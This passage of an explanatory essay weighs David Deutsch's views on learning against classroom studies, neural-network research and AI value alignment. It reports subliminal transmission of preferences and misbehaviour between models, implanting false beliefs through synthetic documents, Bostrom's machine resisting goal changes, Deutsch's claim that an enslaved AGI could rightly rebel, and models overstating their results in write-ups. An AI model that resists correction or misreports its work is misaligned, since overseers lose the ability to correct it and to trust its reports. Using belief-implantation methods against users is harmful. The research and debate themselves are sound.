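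Deutsch thinks children should be free because they are people and have rights, not because freedom would produce better results. He thinks someone who is going to die tomorrow should be free too, although nobody expects them to have a brilliant idea before then. He said that a more liberal education might produce a lot of geniuses, but that he doesn't know. He also thinks that making a society freer is one of the few ways we know to help it progress. A person could believe in these rights and still hold the bucket theory, or reject the bucket theory and still want compulsory schooling.

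Others have made claims about results, which experiments can test, unlike claims about rights. In his 1995 post for Taking Children Seriously, Graham argued that teaching children as if they were buckets wastes their time and can do harm by leaving them with wrong theories they haven't properly tested. Piaget similarly claimed in 1970 that teaching a child something too early, when he could have discovered it himself, prevents him from understanding it completely.

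### Ramps and balls

Klahr and Nigam tested Piaget's claim with 112 third- and fourth-graders in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004). The children had to learn that a fair experiment changes only one thing at a time. Each child had two ramps and could choose how steep, long and rough to make each one, and which of two kinds of ball to roll down it. To find out whether steepness matters, the child should make one ramp steeper and keep everything else the same. If the steeper ramp is also smoother, nobody can tell which difference made the ball go further.

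All the children began by designing four experiments. Half of them, chosen at random, then watched an instructor set up good and bad experiments. For each one, she asked whether they could "tell for sure" from it, then explained why they could or couldn't. The other half kept designing their own experiments, without comment from her. Finally, everyone designed four more.

The researchers left out of this comparison eight children who had got everything right from the start. The average number of good experiments rose from 1.0 to 3.1 among the children with an instructor, and from 0.6 to 1.5 among the others. Forty of the 52 children with an instructor got at least three right, compared with 12 of the 52 without one.

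A week later, a different experimenter asked the children to find faults in two science-fair posters, one of them about whether the number of holes in a ping-pong ball affects how far it flies. According to Piaget, the 12 children who had worked out the method for themselves should have done better than the 40 who had learned it from the instructor. The 12 discoverers made 13.8 valid criticisms on average and the 40 instructed children made 12.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The children in both groups who hadn't mastered the method made only eight or nine. An advantage might have shown up with more than 12 discoverers. But these 12 had succeeded without help, so they were probably good at this sort of thing to begin with, which should have made any advantage easier to see.

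So the instruction wasn't a waste of time, and there is no sign that it left the children with a poorer understanding. But it wasn't much like filling a bucket, because these children had designed experiments themselves, judged each of the instructor's experiments, and then heard whether they were right and why. The discovery group made guesses too, but got none of the criticism that Popper thought learning also requires. A ball rolls down a ramp whether or not the experiment is fair, so nothing they saw could show them when an experiment was unfair.

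Dean and Kuhn (2005) objected that children are unlikely to make much progress by themselves in one short session. In *Direct instruction vs. discovery* (2007), they followed three groups of 15 fourth-graders for longer. One group worked on suitable problems in 12 sessions over ten weeks, another did the same after some direct instruction, and the third had only the instruction. Dean and Kuhn concluded that instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient for children to master the method and retain it. The groups were small, but the result suggests that many children can find this method without being told, if someone keeps giving them problems that require it over ten weeks.

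### How much help?

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, made the best-known case against discovery learning. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner who is searching for a solution has to remember the problem, the goal and what she has already tried, so she has little capacity left to notice anything general about the problem. She doesn't have to search if she studies a worked solution. Experts manage without this help because they already know many patterns and can recall each as a single item. Worked solutions may even slow down learners who have reached that stage.

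Kirschner and colleagues agreed that learners construct their own knowledge, but denied that this is a reason to withhold information, since a learner can construct knowledge from a full explanation as well as from a partial one. They also thought it a mistake to assume that pupils should learn a science the way scientists practise it. Deutsch says that pupils and scientists use the same creative process, but even if he is right, a pupil can be given more clues than the scientist had.

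Their critics complained that they had grouped very different methods together. Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn pointed out in 2007 that students get a lot of structured help in problem-based learning, which many medical schools use. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) answered that requiring a learner to discover a solution always gives her less guidance than presenting it to her. That is true, but she doesn't necessarily learn less. In *Direct Instruction rocks*, a contributor to an American Physical Society publication accepts Klahr's results only if "discovery learning" means that the teacher gives almost no guidance.

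Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, combined the results of 164 studies and found that how well discovery worked depended heavily on how much help learners had. Learners who had to discover things without help scored 0.38 standard deviations lower than learners who were taught explicitly, so the average unassisted learner did about as well as someone 35 per cent of the way up the explicitly taught group. But learners who had feedback or hints, or were asked to explain their reasoning, scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the learners in the comparison groups, and the average assisted learner did better than about 62 per cent of them.

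Some of the comparison groups behind the second figure had only a textbook or no help at all, so it doesn't show that assisted discovery beats good teaching. Both figures may also be too large. In studies of unassisted discovery published in leading journals, explicit teaching was ahead by 0.67 standard deviations, but in unpublished studies there was practically no difference. In the few unpublished studies of assisted discovery, it did worse than the alternatives.

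Alfieri and colleagues also found that some kinds of explicit teaching had a bigger advantage than others. Learners who studied worked examples were 0.63 standard deviations ahead of unassisted learners, whereas those taught directly, such as through lectures and demonstrations, were only 0.29 ahead. So one of the most successful forms of explicit teaching still leaves learners to guess which features of an example matter. The pupils who learned to take one from the column furthest to the left had also seen worked examples.

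### Guessing before the explanation

In *A Time for Telling* (1998), Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford asked when it helps to tell people things. They taught university students about memory research. Some looked for patterns in simplified data from well-known experiments, and others summarised a text about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture that explained the results. A third group looked for patterns in the data twice and had no lecture. Later, all three groups had to predict the results of a new experiment. The students who had studied the data and then heard the lecture did much better than the other two groups.

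The students without a lecture had examined the data most and still didn't find the explanation. Those who had only summarised a text heard the explanation but couldn't do much with it. Schwartz and Bransford thought working with the data had made students notice differences that the lecture could then explain. Popper would have said that this work gave them a problem, and that people who don't yet have the problem can't make much sense of the solution.

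Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, has developed a teaching method that deliberately begins with pupils failing. In one of his tasks, pupils who have never heard of the standard deviation try to invent a way to measure how consistent a footballer is. Suppose one striker scores 10, 12, 12, 12 and 14 goals in five seasons, and another scores 10, 10, 12, 14 and 14. Both average 12. A boy suggests adding up the differences from the average, but the positive and negative differences cancel, giving zero for both players. Then he tries the gap between the best and worst seasons, which is four goals for both players, although the first is clearly more consistent.

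Now the teacher explains the standard deviation. You square each difference so that none is negative, then take the average of the squares and find its square root. The first striker gets about 1.3 and the second about 1.8. The boy didn't invent this method, and few pupils do, but he can see what the squaring is for because he has seen what happens without it. He can also see why the method uses every season and not just two.

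This shows how an explanation can help someone who still has to do the guessing. The teacher's explanation rules out nearly all of the countless things one could do with five numbers. It also shows the boy what was wrong with his own attempts, which he might not have noticed by himself. But he still has to work out what the explanation means. He may think that the point of squaring is to make the numbers bigger, and the teacher won't know this until she asks him to use the method on something new. *Fallibilist analysis of epistemic assumptions underlying the AHS-curriculum* (Lischka, 2024), a Vienna master's thesis inspired by Deutsch, defines teaching as helping people to create knowledge and doesn't propose to abolish teaching.

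In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies that compared starting with a problem and starting with instruction. Learners who tried the problem first did better by 0.36 standard deviations. For children in the second to fifth grades, however, the results favoured instruction first, possibly because young children don't yet know enough to make guesses worth correcting. Learners got an explanation in both orders, so these studies don't support leaving it out.

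### Getting the answer from a chatbot

Chatbots have made it easy to get an answer without guessing. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested the effect on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics problems after a lesson, then took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. Another could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give them the answers. A third used a version instructed to give hints instead, with information from teachers about the correct solutions and common mistakes.

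The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those with only books, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. They had often just asked for the answer, and they didn't think they had learned any less. The pupils with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better during practice and about as well as the books-only group in the exam. The comparison between the chatbots isn't perfect, because the ordinary one got many of the problems wrong. But a more accurate chatbot wouldn't remove the temptation to copy, and might well increase it.

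So pupils can copy down a correct answer and still be unable to solve the next problem, as Deutsch would expect. But students did learn from a chatbot in a study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), which compared it with classes in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The researchers had set it up to take students through a problem one step at a time without giving away the full solution. The 194 students learned one topic with the chatbot and another in class, where they solved problems in groups with help from the instructors. They typically learned more than twice as much with the chatbot, but they were tested straight after the lessons, so the study doesn't show how long the difference lasted.

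### Whose question is it?

In all these trials, adults decided what the learners should know and then measured whether they knew it. Deutsch objects to adults making that decision, so the trials can't settle his disagreement with schools. Lischka begins his thesis with a passage that quotes Popper's description of what schools offer, "unwanted answers to unasked questions". Klahr and Nigam's discovery group was given a question the learners hadn't asked and wasn't told the answer. Nobody in Taking Children Seriously recommends that. They would approve of a girl who builds a marble run, wonders why the marble keeps flying off at the second bend, and asks her mother, who explains it.

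A trial of the philosophy itself would be very hard to run. Researchers can't randomly assign children to be brought up without coercion, and parents who choose to do it probably differ from other parents in many ways. It is also unclear what to measure. If the children did become more different from one another than anyone can imagine, one might know a lot about marble runs and another about Latin, and a standard test would miss most of it. This kind of evidence is therefore unlikely to refute Deutsch's view or give it much support.

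The trials raise one difficulty for Deutsch. The children whose ramp experiments were flawed didn't know there was anything to ask about, because their experiments seemed to work. A child may badly want to know which ramp is faster and still never wonder whether her test was fair. Deutsch says that adults should think about what children might want to know, so an adult could point out the problem. The child might then be fascinated, or she might say that she just likes rolling balls down ramps. In that case Deutsch would let her carry on, while most schools would make her finish the lesson.

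## Do machines receive knowledge or rebuild it?

Researchers can use neural networks to test parts of Deutsch's argument that they can't test in classrooms. A network can't refuse a lesson as a child can, and researchers can inspect every number in it, whereas they can't look inside a child's head to see what she made of the lesson.

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations that use numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Developers give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and work out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. They move every weight a little in the better direction, then go on to the next example. For instance, a network might have a single weight, 1, by which it multiplies its input. Given 3, it outputs 3, but the right answer is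 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is −18, and a step against the slope of one-hundredth its size raises the weight to 1.18 and the output to 3.54. After enough steps, the weight settles at 2. A large language model has billions of weights, and for most of its training the right answer is the next word fragment in a piece of text.

### Copying the weights

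Anyone who has a network's weights can load them onto a second machine, which can then, without any training, do everything the first can. Deutsch's first premise is that people cannot read the physical form of ideas in someone else's brain. That premise does not hold here, because the weights are a list of numbers in a file. People can copy these numbers without knowing what they do, just as a cell copies its DNA without understanding it.

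Deutsch told Naval that duplicating an artificial mind would produce an exact copy, but he was mainly concerned with the practical side. Two copies on one computer would each get half the memory and half the processing time, so the copy would need its own computer, which somebody would have to buy. He thought an artificial mind should own the computer it runs on, since otherwise it would be a slave.

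He could add that copying isn't teaching, because it produces a second machine with the knowledge without any pupil having learned anything. If the second machine was blank, it had no ideas to begin with, and if it already had some, the new weights replace them.

Researchers can now copy a single lesson, though, and that is closer to teaching. Developers usually make an assistant in two stages, first training a base model on an enormous amount of text and then training it further to be helpful. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained a base model on some new documents and recorded how much each weight changed. Then they added those changes to the weights of the finished assistant:

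new assistant = old assistant + (base model after the lesson − base model before it)

The assistant had never processed the documents, but it now answered as if it had, and it kept most of its other abilities. The researchers call this grafting, and it worked on a model with 284 billion weights. This is plainly copying, and the assistant didn't guess any of what it gained. But grafting works here because the assistant was developed from that base model, so most of its weights still have much the same function. There is no reason to expect the same numbers to mean anything in an unrelated network.

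### A method that wasn't in the examples

When developers train a network on examples, they don't know what its weights should be, so the training has to find them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained to add the way people add hours on a clock, where three hours after ten is one o'clock. The clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 pairs of hours, and the network trained on the correct answers for 30 per cent of them. It received the hours as 113 separate symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

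At first the model memorised the training pairs, so it soon got all of them right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it was getting nearly all the others right too. The researchers then examined its weights to find out how.

The network had arranged the numbers in a circle and was adding them by adding their angles. On a circle where consecutive numbers are *k* places apart, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/113. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them using school trigonometry, such as

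cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right. If *k* is 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose it instead. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five scores are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it about −2.

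The examples contained no trigonometry, so the network can't have copied the method from them. It is less clear whether the network arrived at the method by conjecture and criticism. The training procedure determined which way each weight moved, which looks like the instruction from outside that Popper thought played no part in learning. But the corrections were based only on answers and included no description of circles.

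There was also something like criticism, though it didn't come from the examples. The memorised answers were all correct, so no training pair could refute them. They disappeared because of weight decay, a rule the researchers had added that keeps shrinking every weight, so that only the useful ones stay large. Nanda and colleagues found that the network built up the circles gradually while it still relied on memory, and that the memorised answers faded afterwards. Without such a rule, the network never got beyond memorising. Deutsch could rightly say that the researchers, not the network, had set the standard for a good answer, but every successful learner needs some bias that didn't come from the evidence, and people didn't choose all of theirs either.

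Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that differently built networks seemed to have found different methods for adding on a clock with 59 hours. The researchers thought that one network added angles, and they called this method the Clock. Another network lacked a component that makes it easy to multiply, and it seemed to use the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 11 and 7 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. The network could therefore find the answer from the slice of the disc that the midpoint fell in, so the researchers called this method the Pizza.

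The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. On the clock, 10 plus 4 makes 2 and 11 plus 5 makes 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers restricted it to one circle, it got 33 per cent of the answers right, and with three it got 91 per cent.

Later work has undermined most of what looked like a good illustration of ambiguity, with two ideas formed from the same examples. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at whole groups of neurons together. The two were nearly identical, and both looked like the Pizza. The researchers concluded that a true Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally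 in practice. Only a design that took in the two numbers side by side arranged them differently, on a surface shaped like a ring doughnut.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares the shared method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the Pizza network, one group of neurons narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, other groups narrow it to numbers at other intervals, and only one number fits them all.

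Networks trained differently have since developed related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image-generating network that received its numbers as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network learned to multiply on a clock by turning the problem into addition. On a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, you add their places in that list, second and third, and look up the fifth entry, which is 5. This is correct because 2 times 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7.

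Deutsch expects learners to converge on good ideas, and these networks did so from different random starting weights. But clock arithmetic probably has few workable methods, and the networks were built from similar parts. Zhong and colleagues also suspect that the circles that survive training were already faintly present among the random starting weights. If so, training partly selects from patterns that arose by chance, as in Jerne's theory of antibodies. The network still recreates knowledge, because it builds a method from clues instead of receiving it, but it doesn't recreate an explanation. It can only output one of 113 symbols, so it would fail all of Hills's tests of understanding.

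### Owls in a list of numbers

Developers often train one model on another model's output, for instance to give a small model some of a large one's abilities. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the model being trained can pick up more than the output seems to contain. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers such as 654, 823, 571. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those lists. The lists contain only numbers, but afterwards the student names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions. In similar experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the share of one student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent.

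Cloud and colleagues thought the shared starting point explained this. A model with two weights can show how. It multiplies two input numbers by its weights and adds the results. Teacher and student both begin with the weights 1 and 1, and training the teacher to love owls changes its weights to 1.2 and 1.1. Both then receive an input unrelated to owls, say 1 and 3. The teacher outputs 4.5 and the student 4. A small correction for that error might move the student's weights to 1.025 and 1.075, both closer to the teacher's. Other inputs might move one weight closer and the other further away, but a small enough correction always brings the pair closer overall.

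In a large network, the effect of each weight depends on all the others. If the student started from different random weights than the teacher, its weights have different effects, so imitating the numbers the teacher produced needn't bring it any closer to favoring owls. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started independently.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the teacher and student don't have to start as the same model, though with number lists a shared start makes a very large difference. They trained thousands of small students and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did. When teacher and student had started as the same model, 97 per cent of students passed this test, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points.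 When they had different starting weights and had trained on their texts in a different order, 19 per cent passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that kept only those frequencies, students in the main family of models still acquired between 40 and 92 per cent as much of the preference as they did from the original lists. In another family it was at most 36 per cent, so the order of the numbers must sometimes matter too.

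Nief and colleagues had argued that the whole effect is an artefact of a common shortcut, training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and often when they changed the model's standing instructions before testing it. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights, so it isn't only an artefact of the shortcut, though it may well be fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a further disagreement about how the preference passes from teacher to student. Some researchers think it depends on the few places in a list where a teacher with another favourite would have chosen a different number. Others think the student acquires a single direction of change in its internal activity.

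Shared origins no longer gave a consistent advantage when students could learn from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, not just from the words themselves. But those probabilities include the ones for animal words, even if no animal word appears in the text, so it's much less surprising that students pick up the preference.

A student model trained on a teacher model's number lists can acquire the teacher's preference for owls without inferring it from the lists. As Deutsch's third premise implies, the lists are compatible with any number of preferences. The student doesn't have to choose between them, because training it to match the numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's. The preference is transmitted through behaviour without anything that resembles a guess, but this works well only when the teacher and student were almost the same to begin with.

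It also gives more weight to Deutsch's remark that different brains probably encode the same idea differently, because a learner can evidently get far more from a teacher's behaviour when the two are built in the same way. Human pupils can't rely on this, since no two people, not even identical twins, start with identical brains. Moreover, the models pass on a preference for an animal, a tree or a colour, or in some experiments a tendency to misbehave, and a preference is much easier to pass on than an explanation.

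### Cakes at 450 degrees

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to give a model one new belief without changing its others. Most of the beliefs tested were false, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The first method states the claim persuasively in the model's standing instructions. The second edits the weights directly to change what the model associates with a subject. The third trains the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim is true.

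A model that only repeats a sentence about cakes doesn't believe it in any useful sense. So the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They also challenged the claim, and checked whether the model's internal activity in response to it looked more like its activity for true statements or for false ones.

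Direct editing did worst, often getting one consequence of the claim into the model without the others. Instructions worked well until someone questioned the claim, and then the model tended to abandon it. Models trained on the documents used the false baking temperature of 450 degrees in their code and estimates, and they kept most of the less far-fetched claims through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. More time to think made little difference. One model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake at 350, but it still chose 450.

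Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less secure. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, a model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues gave it a text containing that law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. Someone who had really changed her mind about gravity would have had to rethink much else, because under a cube law the slightest disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. The researchers had anticipated some of these difficulties, such as whether a year would still be the same length, and wrote a detailed background story for each claim, so some of the connections the models made were already in the documents.

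Implanted beliefs can also spread too far. Nutter and colleagues trained a finished assistant directly on documents that described invented companies and people as real. Its estimate of the chance that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55 per cent. This could be another case of ambiguity, because documents about an unfamiliar company fit both the idea that this company exists and the idea that unfamiliar names usually belong to something real. Nutter and colleagues suspect instead that the direct training disrupts whatever the assistant's second stage of training had made coherent. Their grafting results support this, because when they added the same lesson from the base model, the figures were only 18 and 25 per cent, and the assistant believed in the intended companies just as firmly.

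A well-connected belief could in principle be written directly into a model, although these results seem at first to favour Deutsch. A fact that researchers wrote straight into the weights stayed isolated, while one that the model had to piece together from thousands of documents became connected to other things. But documents affect a model only by changing its weights, so someone who knew which changes to make could make them directly. Grafting does this, although somebody must first train a model to find the changes. Nobody knows how to work them out without training, so at present a well-connected belief has to come from a network that learned it.

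### Deutsch's test for a machine that thinks

Deutsch wouldn't count any of this as learning in the human sense, because he thinks present AI doesn't think or create explanations. He has no doubt that a machine with the right program could, but he thinks that program is still missing. He told Patel that a computer with enough memory and speed can run any program a brain can, including whatever program makes people fall in love.

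He also doesn't count success in new situations as evidence of thought. A wolf chasing a rabbit can steer through a pattern of trees it has never seen. Deutsch attributes this to a very sophisticated program in its genes, which would make another wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. He contrasted this with people telling a scary story about a wolf round a campfire, which he said requires much less sophisticated programming but is creative, just as forming an explanation is. Language models now write such stories too, so he needs another way to distinguish them from people.

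By 2025, Deutsch was describing human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning prompts into output, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He added that scientists see a problem and guess at explanations, rather than extracting theories from data. He thinks we know people are general intelligences by telling their story.

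Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory) and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind about current models since then. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him on 30 July 2026 titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence".

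Later, in November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. No teacher could have passed on the proof, because nobody had one. Deutsch told Naval that people create knowledge in mathematics, computer science and physics in the same way, so he can't dismiss the result as merely mathematics. He also objected to Solomonoff's ideal learner because a real learner has to come up with a few promising candidates, so he can't attribute the proof to exhaustive search. If a machine contributed such candidates here, it would have a good part of what he says is missing. AI's contribution is clearer in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since Anthropic reported that its model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

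Neither result shows whether a machine can choose a problem. The Riemann hypothesis has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so people had already judged it worth attempting. But people often don't choose their problems either. Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars because his employer, Tycho Brahe, assigned it to him, though he chose his own standard for a solution. He rejected a theory that matched Brahe's observations to within eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, because he knew the observations were more accurate than that.

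AI models showed much less of this kind of judgement in an experiment that the research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026, in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?". Two models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a way of training AI, and Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. Epoch found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and that their write-ups overstated what they had done, whereas Kepler had looked for the fault in his own theory. Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but they still didn't fully solve the task, rather like the laser builders who had read all the papers.

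This was only one task, and it was hard to learn from. A computer can check a mathematical proof exactly, so a machine can tell which of its attempts failed. Training experiments are slow and expensive, and a small improvement may be luck. The contrast with the mathematical results may therefore reflect how easily mistakes can be detected in each field as much as any general lack of creativity.

The test that Deutsch accepted has its own weakness, because a language model can give a fluent reason for picking any problem, whether or not that reason influenced the choice. By Deutsch's third premise, its explanation would fit an unlimited number of accounts of what really happened. The same is true of a physicist's explanation, and we usually believe physicists if they can answer further questions about it. Researchers could also look inside a machine, as they did with the network that added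 hours on a clock, to see whether the reason it gave played any part, though a choice of problem would be far harder to trace than a sum.

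## Can values be put into a machine, or must it arrive at them itself?

A physicist who works on quantum gravity instead of taking a better-paid job is acting on values, which are ideas about what is worth doing. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch calls objectives "ideas like any others", so he thinks a machine able to think would have to arrive at its own by conjecture and criticism, as people do.

Deutsch contrasts a chess program with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think. Programmers have improved chess programs by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves that are likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it might also refuse to play, give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent another game. He thinks a chess program plays well because its makers have excluded such ideas.

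Deutsch therefore says that a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI, as it is to creative thought in people. It would push the machine towards a goal somebody else had already chosen, when part of the point of thinking is to find better goals. He had made a similar case in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for Aeon. In a passage reprinted in io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he writes that programming a running AGI "constitutes education" and debate, about morals as well as facts.

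Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child. It should have full human rights and belong to the same culture as everyone else, in an open society where people can criticise ideas and choose their own rewards. If its makers forced it to work for them, it would be a slave and morally entitled to rebel. Courts could still fine an AGI that broke the law, which would leave it with less hardware to run on. But he expects most AGIs, like most people, to keep their promises for reasons other than fear of punishment.

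Deutsch thinks none of this applies to present AI, because it has no thoughts to suppress. He writes that giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but does it no harm. He told The Spectator that large language models are not the way to achieve AGI, so experiments on them can't refute his view of thinking machines. But they can show whether examples of good conduct are as ambiguous as he thinks all behaviour is, and whether a learner needs to think to learn a value from those examples.

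### Could a creative machine have a fixed goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. In his best-known example, a machine's only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It might do brilliant work in metallurgy and economics to achieve this. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since a later version with a different goal would make fewer paper clips.

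The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker challenged Deutsch with a similar argument in a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He asked why a powerful computer should mind being a slave if nobody had given it a desire for freedom. Deutsch replied that a creative machine can't be obedient, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will require. Someone looking for more electricity in 1900 would not have expected the answer to involve uranium, and a machine unable to think of uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

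Pinker accepted that such a machine might need unlimited knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values to do so. If it couldn't change those values, he said, it would eventually reach a dead end.

That is convincing for goals people adopt as a means to something else, but less so for final goals. A mother whose child has a rare disease may teach herself biochemistry and change her mind several times about which treatment to pursue, without ever reconsidering whether she wants the child to live. Her fixed goal doesn't seem to make her a worse biochemist. Deutsch could say that she can reconsider it but sees no reason to, whereas a machine with a built-in goal couldn't. But it isn't clear why that difference would affect the biochemistry. Obedience doesn't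 always prevent invention, either. Andrei Tupolev designed one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War while a prisoner of the secret police.

Deutsch's argument is stronger for goals whose meaning becomes unclear as knowledge grows. Suppose someone in 1900 had built a machine to keep people alive. Half a century later, it would have had to decide how to treat patients on ventilators whose hearts were still beating after their brains had died. Its original instruction wouldn't have covered them, so the machine would have needed some idea of why being alive matters.

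Deutsch's belief in moral truths doesn't refute Bostrom, because a machine might know such truths and not care about them. Deutsch also argues that forcing a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so a machine obsessed with paper clips would be less dangerous than Bostrom supposes. His evidence is that prehistoric societies stagnated, but there are several other possible explanations for that.

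### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees with Deutsch that giving a powerful machine a fixed, fully specified objective is a mistake. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do.

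Suppose such a machine is deciding whether to book a flight for a woman. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the flight is worth £100 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she would rather stay at home and the flight would leave her £100 worse off. If it books without asking, the expected benefit is 0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £100 = £40. If it lets her cancel first, the possible loss falls to zero and the expected benefit rises to £70. So the machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to let her stop it. If it were sure that she wanted to go, letting her cancel would gain nothing.

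Russell's machine guesses what people want and they correct its guesses, which is rather like conjecture and criticism. But the machine is not allowed to question its aim of satisfying their preferences. Deutsch would presumably regard a thinking machine built this way as a slave.

The example also assumes that the woman cancels only when she doesn't want to go. If the machine estimates that she often cancels by mistake, it has less reason to let her cancel. To infer what people want from their actions, it needs information about how often and in what ways they fail to do what they want.

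### Telling wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine can't learn a person's values from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The reward function gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour and includes all her mistakes and biases, so her behaviour is *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any values, some planner leads from the values to the behaviour.

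Take a woman who smokes after dinner. Two accounts fit:

- Smoking is worth 1 to her and not smoking 0, and she does what she values most.
- Smoking is worth −1 to her and not smoking 0, and she does what she values least.

Watching her for longer won't help, because reversing both her values and her way of choosing always leaves her behaviour the same. Asking her won't help either, because saying that she wishes she could stop is more behaviour, and both accounts can be extended to cover it.

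Scientists often deal with ambiguity by preferring the simpler theory, but these two accounts are about equally simple, since the second only adds a couple of minus signs. Her friends would probably give a third account, that she wants to stop and usually acts sensibly but gives in to cravings after meals. This account is the most believable of the three, but a preference for simplicity counts against it. It is also the most complicated, because it has to specify when she gives in and how strong the cravings are. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov's description length. They prove that the reversed account is about as short as the original, given a reasonable programming language, but only argue informally that realistic accounts are longer.

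Whatever the machine does on the woman's behalf, there is some set of values that fits her behaviour and by which its conduct would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

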